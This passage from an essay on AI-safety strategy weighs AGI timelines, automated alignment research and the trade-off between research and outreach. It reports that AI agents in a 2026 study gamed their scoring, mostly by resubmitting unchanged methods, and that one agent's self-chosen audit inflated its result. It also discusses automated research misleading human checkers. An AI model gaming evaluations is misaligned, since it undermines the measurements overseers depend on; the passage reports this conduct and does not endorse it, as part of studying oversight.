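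Nobody knows whether the field could delay AGI by even a day. Cook and Corlouer expected that it could do so little to delay an early arrival that leaving this effect out of their model would hardly change their results, though they were less sure of this for later arrivals. Someone who agrees with them should give the model's split more weight than someone who agrees with Grace.

### Shorter deadlines

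When Cook and Corlouer published their model, their short deadline was a median arrival of 2030. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, now thinks the median arrival date for superintelligence might be early 2028 without a slowdown. He relies heavily on a November 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR about how far Anthropic has automated its AI research. *AI #193*, an issue of an AI newsletter, quotes Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, which warns that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The warning is weak evidence about dates, because companies have to disclose risks in such filings and some investors may see this one as good news.

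A short deadline is worst for work that pays off slowly. The table below gives the chance that work becomes useful before advanced AI arrives, assuming that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The delays are invented.

| Work | Useful after | Median arrival in 2 years | Median arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading an AI company's staff | 6 months | 84% | 97% |
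| Building a new safety test | 1 year | 71% | 93% |
| Interesting a student in a research career | 5 years | 18% | 71% |

When the median falls from ten years to two, the student's career loses three quarters of its value, the test loses about a quarter, and outreach to company staff loses less than the test. A short deadline is therefore a reason to prefer quick work, whether outreach or technical research, and it weakens the case for field-building most.

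A short timeline also reduces one disadvantage of influence, which is that it fades faster than research. At Cook's rates of fading, if AGI arrives in ten years, a field will still have 8% of the influence it builds now and 74% of the research it does now. If AGI arrives in two years, it will have 61% of the influence and 94% of the research. A field with plenty of time could start with research and build influence later, but a field with two years has to do both now.

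In the model, shorter deadlines mainly change how fast the funder should spend. In the medium-difficulty scenario, it should spend about 30% of its capital a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. The even split between research and influence hardly changes. For someone who expects AGI soon, the model in most cases doesn't support giving up on an early arrival and preparing for a later one instead.

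The field does not have to agree on exactly when advanced AI will arrive. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared median forecasts of 2027 and 2039. A funder that switched from near certainty in the 2039 forecast to near certainty in the 2027 one, and changed its spending to match, improved its expected success by 35 to 40%. The opposite switch improved it by 20%. Changing its confidence by less than ten percentage points made almost no improvement.

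Jurkovic goes further than the model. He thinks that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that would take longer. He recommends persuading AI companies to slow down voluntarily, or lobbying California's government. He would lobby in Washington if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. His recommendations don't include a video series for the general public, which would have to change many people's minds before it affected a company or a law.

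Jurkovic also thinks many technical people might do more good by supporting a pause. They could measure how far AI companies have automated their research, or investigate incidents in which models misbehaved. Ruth's skills suit this well, and she could do it without leaving technical work. He would still keep some people on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

Rodriguez similarly tells people who expect superintelligence within a year or two, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, that next year may be their last chance to make a difference. But if advanced AI takes ten years, a field that stopped training researchers in 2026 would have fewer experienced people when it needed them. A field can guard against this by keeping some members on slow work, even if most of the field expects advanced AI soon.

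### Machines that do safety research

AI systems are starting to do some of the research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced an experiment in which AI agents worked on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

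A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in much smaller models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

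For each kind of behaviour, the agents first surveyed the literature. Five of them then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

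The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% therefore closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

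The top-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced almost all the behaviours in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

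The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

But the comparison was very uneven. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas for each behaviour, so random errors probably inflate the agents' best score more than the best human score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

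In another test, 30 sets of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. However, all of them had read the same literature, most of it presumably by people. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though there was only one run of each kind. So the agents may have needed human ideas from the literature, but not a new one from the person supervising them.

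Results were weaker on a harder task that is closer to real use. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. The agent used the same automated audit to choose its training data and to measure success, which probably inflated the score.

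All these tasks had a score that a computer could calculate. Nobody has such a score for whether a superintelligent system would stay honest, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was bolder than the current one. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic, which sells the model that performed so well, although the team has published its code.

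### Are human research hours worth less or more?

If a machine can do Ruth's research for $4 an hour, she gives up little by spending ten hours on outreach. But if good researchers have to direct the machines, the field could lose more research from those ten hours than it did before.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter what share of it people do. In the multiplicative model, human researchers supervise AI as a professor supervises students, so total progress is human understanding multiplied by AI labour.

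Suppose people contribute 100 units of research, and AI then makes the total ten times as large. In the additive model, people produce a tenth of the total, so cutting their hours by 10% reduces the total by 1%. In the multiplicative model, the same cut reduces it by 10%. If the value of research is proportional to the square root of its amount, an extra hour of human research is worth about a third as much as before AI in the additive model, and about three times as much in the multiplicative one.

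The additive model also strengthens the argument for a delay. If AI will soon do most of the work, today's human research matters less than having enough time to use AI safely. The multiplicative model favours learning as much as possible now, because a researcher's understanding will be more useful once they have AI to direct.

The study by Chen and colleagues gives some support to both models. People added little by suggesting starting ideas, as the additive model would predict. But the agents depended on people's choice of the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to new tests.

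In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments before the judgement needed to decide what to measure. He thinks this raises the priority of work that complements automated experiments, such as choosing better measures. Ruth builds tests, so her time may be becoming more valuable relative to that of a colleague who invents training methods, whose time may be losing value. If agents will make 150 attempts to pass any test she publishes, the quality of each test now determines whether a larger amount of research is useful or misleading.

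Checking the machines' work is another job for people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. AI agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong once in 100,000 cases. If their errors all come from one shared assumption that turns out to be false, all five will be wrong in one case out of ten.

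Agents sometimes cheated even in the well-measured tasks. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

An hour of checking is valuable only if the checker finds mistakes. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors and rejects no correct results leaves 80 correct results and 10 wrong ones, which raises the share that are correct from 80% to 89%. A reviewer who catches no errors leaves that share at 80% and only gives people false confidence in the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that many projects treat a human's presence as proof that someone has verified the results. It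 concludes that human review needs testing like any other check.

One reply to the multiplicative model is that the supervisor's expertise probably won't be the bottleneck for long, and that better tools for overseeing AI will probably help more. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a later stage in which AI proposes its own measures and research directions, while people act more like a grant-making body. If that stage comes soon, Ruth's advantage in building tests may last only a few years.

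### Is outreach automated too?

If AI reduces the effort that research takes, outreach becomes relatively more attractive only if AI doesn't reduce the effort of outreach in the same way. AI can help draft scripts and edit and translate videos. The newsletter *AI #193* notes that AI already makes technical slides, though with far too much text unless the user prevents it. None of the experiments on automated safety research measured how much AI helps with these tasks.

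Making outreach material easier to produce also has a different effect from making research easier, because everyone can use a new safety method at once, while each viewer has only so many hours to watch videos. If everyone, including campaigners and AI companies, can make ten times as many videos, people won't watch ten times as much. Speakers whom the audience trusts may then be what's scarce. 80,000 Hours advises people worried about AI to speak frankly to friends, family and colleagues, because people decide which views are reasonable partly by listening to those they trust. People listen to Ruth because of her years of work, which an AI system can't supply even if it writes what she says.

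One reply to the multiplicative model also lists policy among the problems where AI will struggle to speed up progress, and recommends working on such problems before automated research takes off. Even if a minister can read an AI's briefing in minutes, building a majority for a law can still take months.

Suppose AI makes research ten times as productive and leaves influence unchanged. In Cook and Corlouer's formula, whether the field should then move money and people into influence depends on how well influence and research can replace each other. The formula here is the simplified version, with all the spending in one year and equal weights.

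| ρ | Best share for research now | Best share if research becomes ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Cook's guess) | 60% | 76% |
| Close to 0 | 60% | 60% |
| −1 (poor substitutes) | 59% | 19% |

If Cook's guess is right, the field should spend more on research, because the same money and time now produce more of it, and research can partly make up for a lack of influence. If research is a poor substitute for influence, the field will soon have more research than it can get anyone to use, and most additional money and time should go to influence. Krueger warns that competition could push companies to ignore a working safety method, a situation that would resemble the bottom row. A method so cheap and useful that companies would adopt it without pressure belongs nearer the top.
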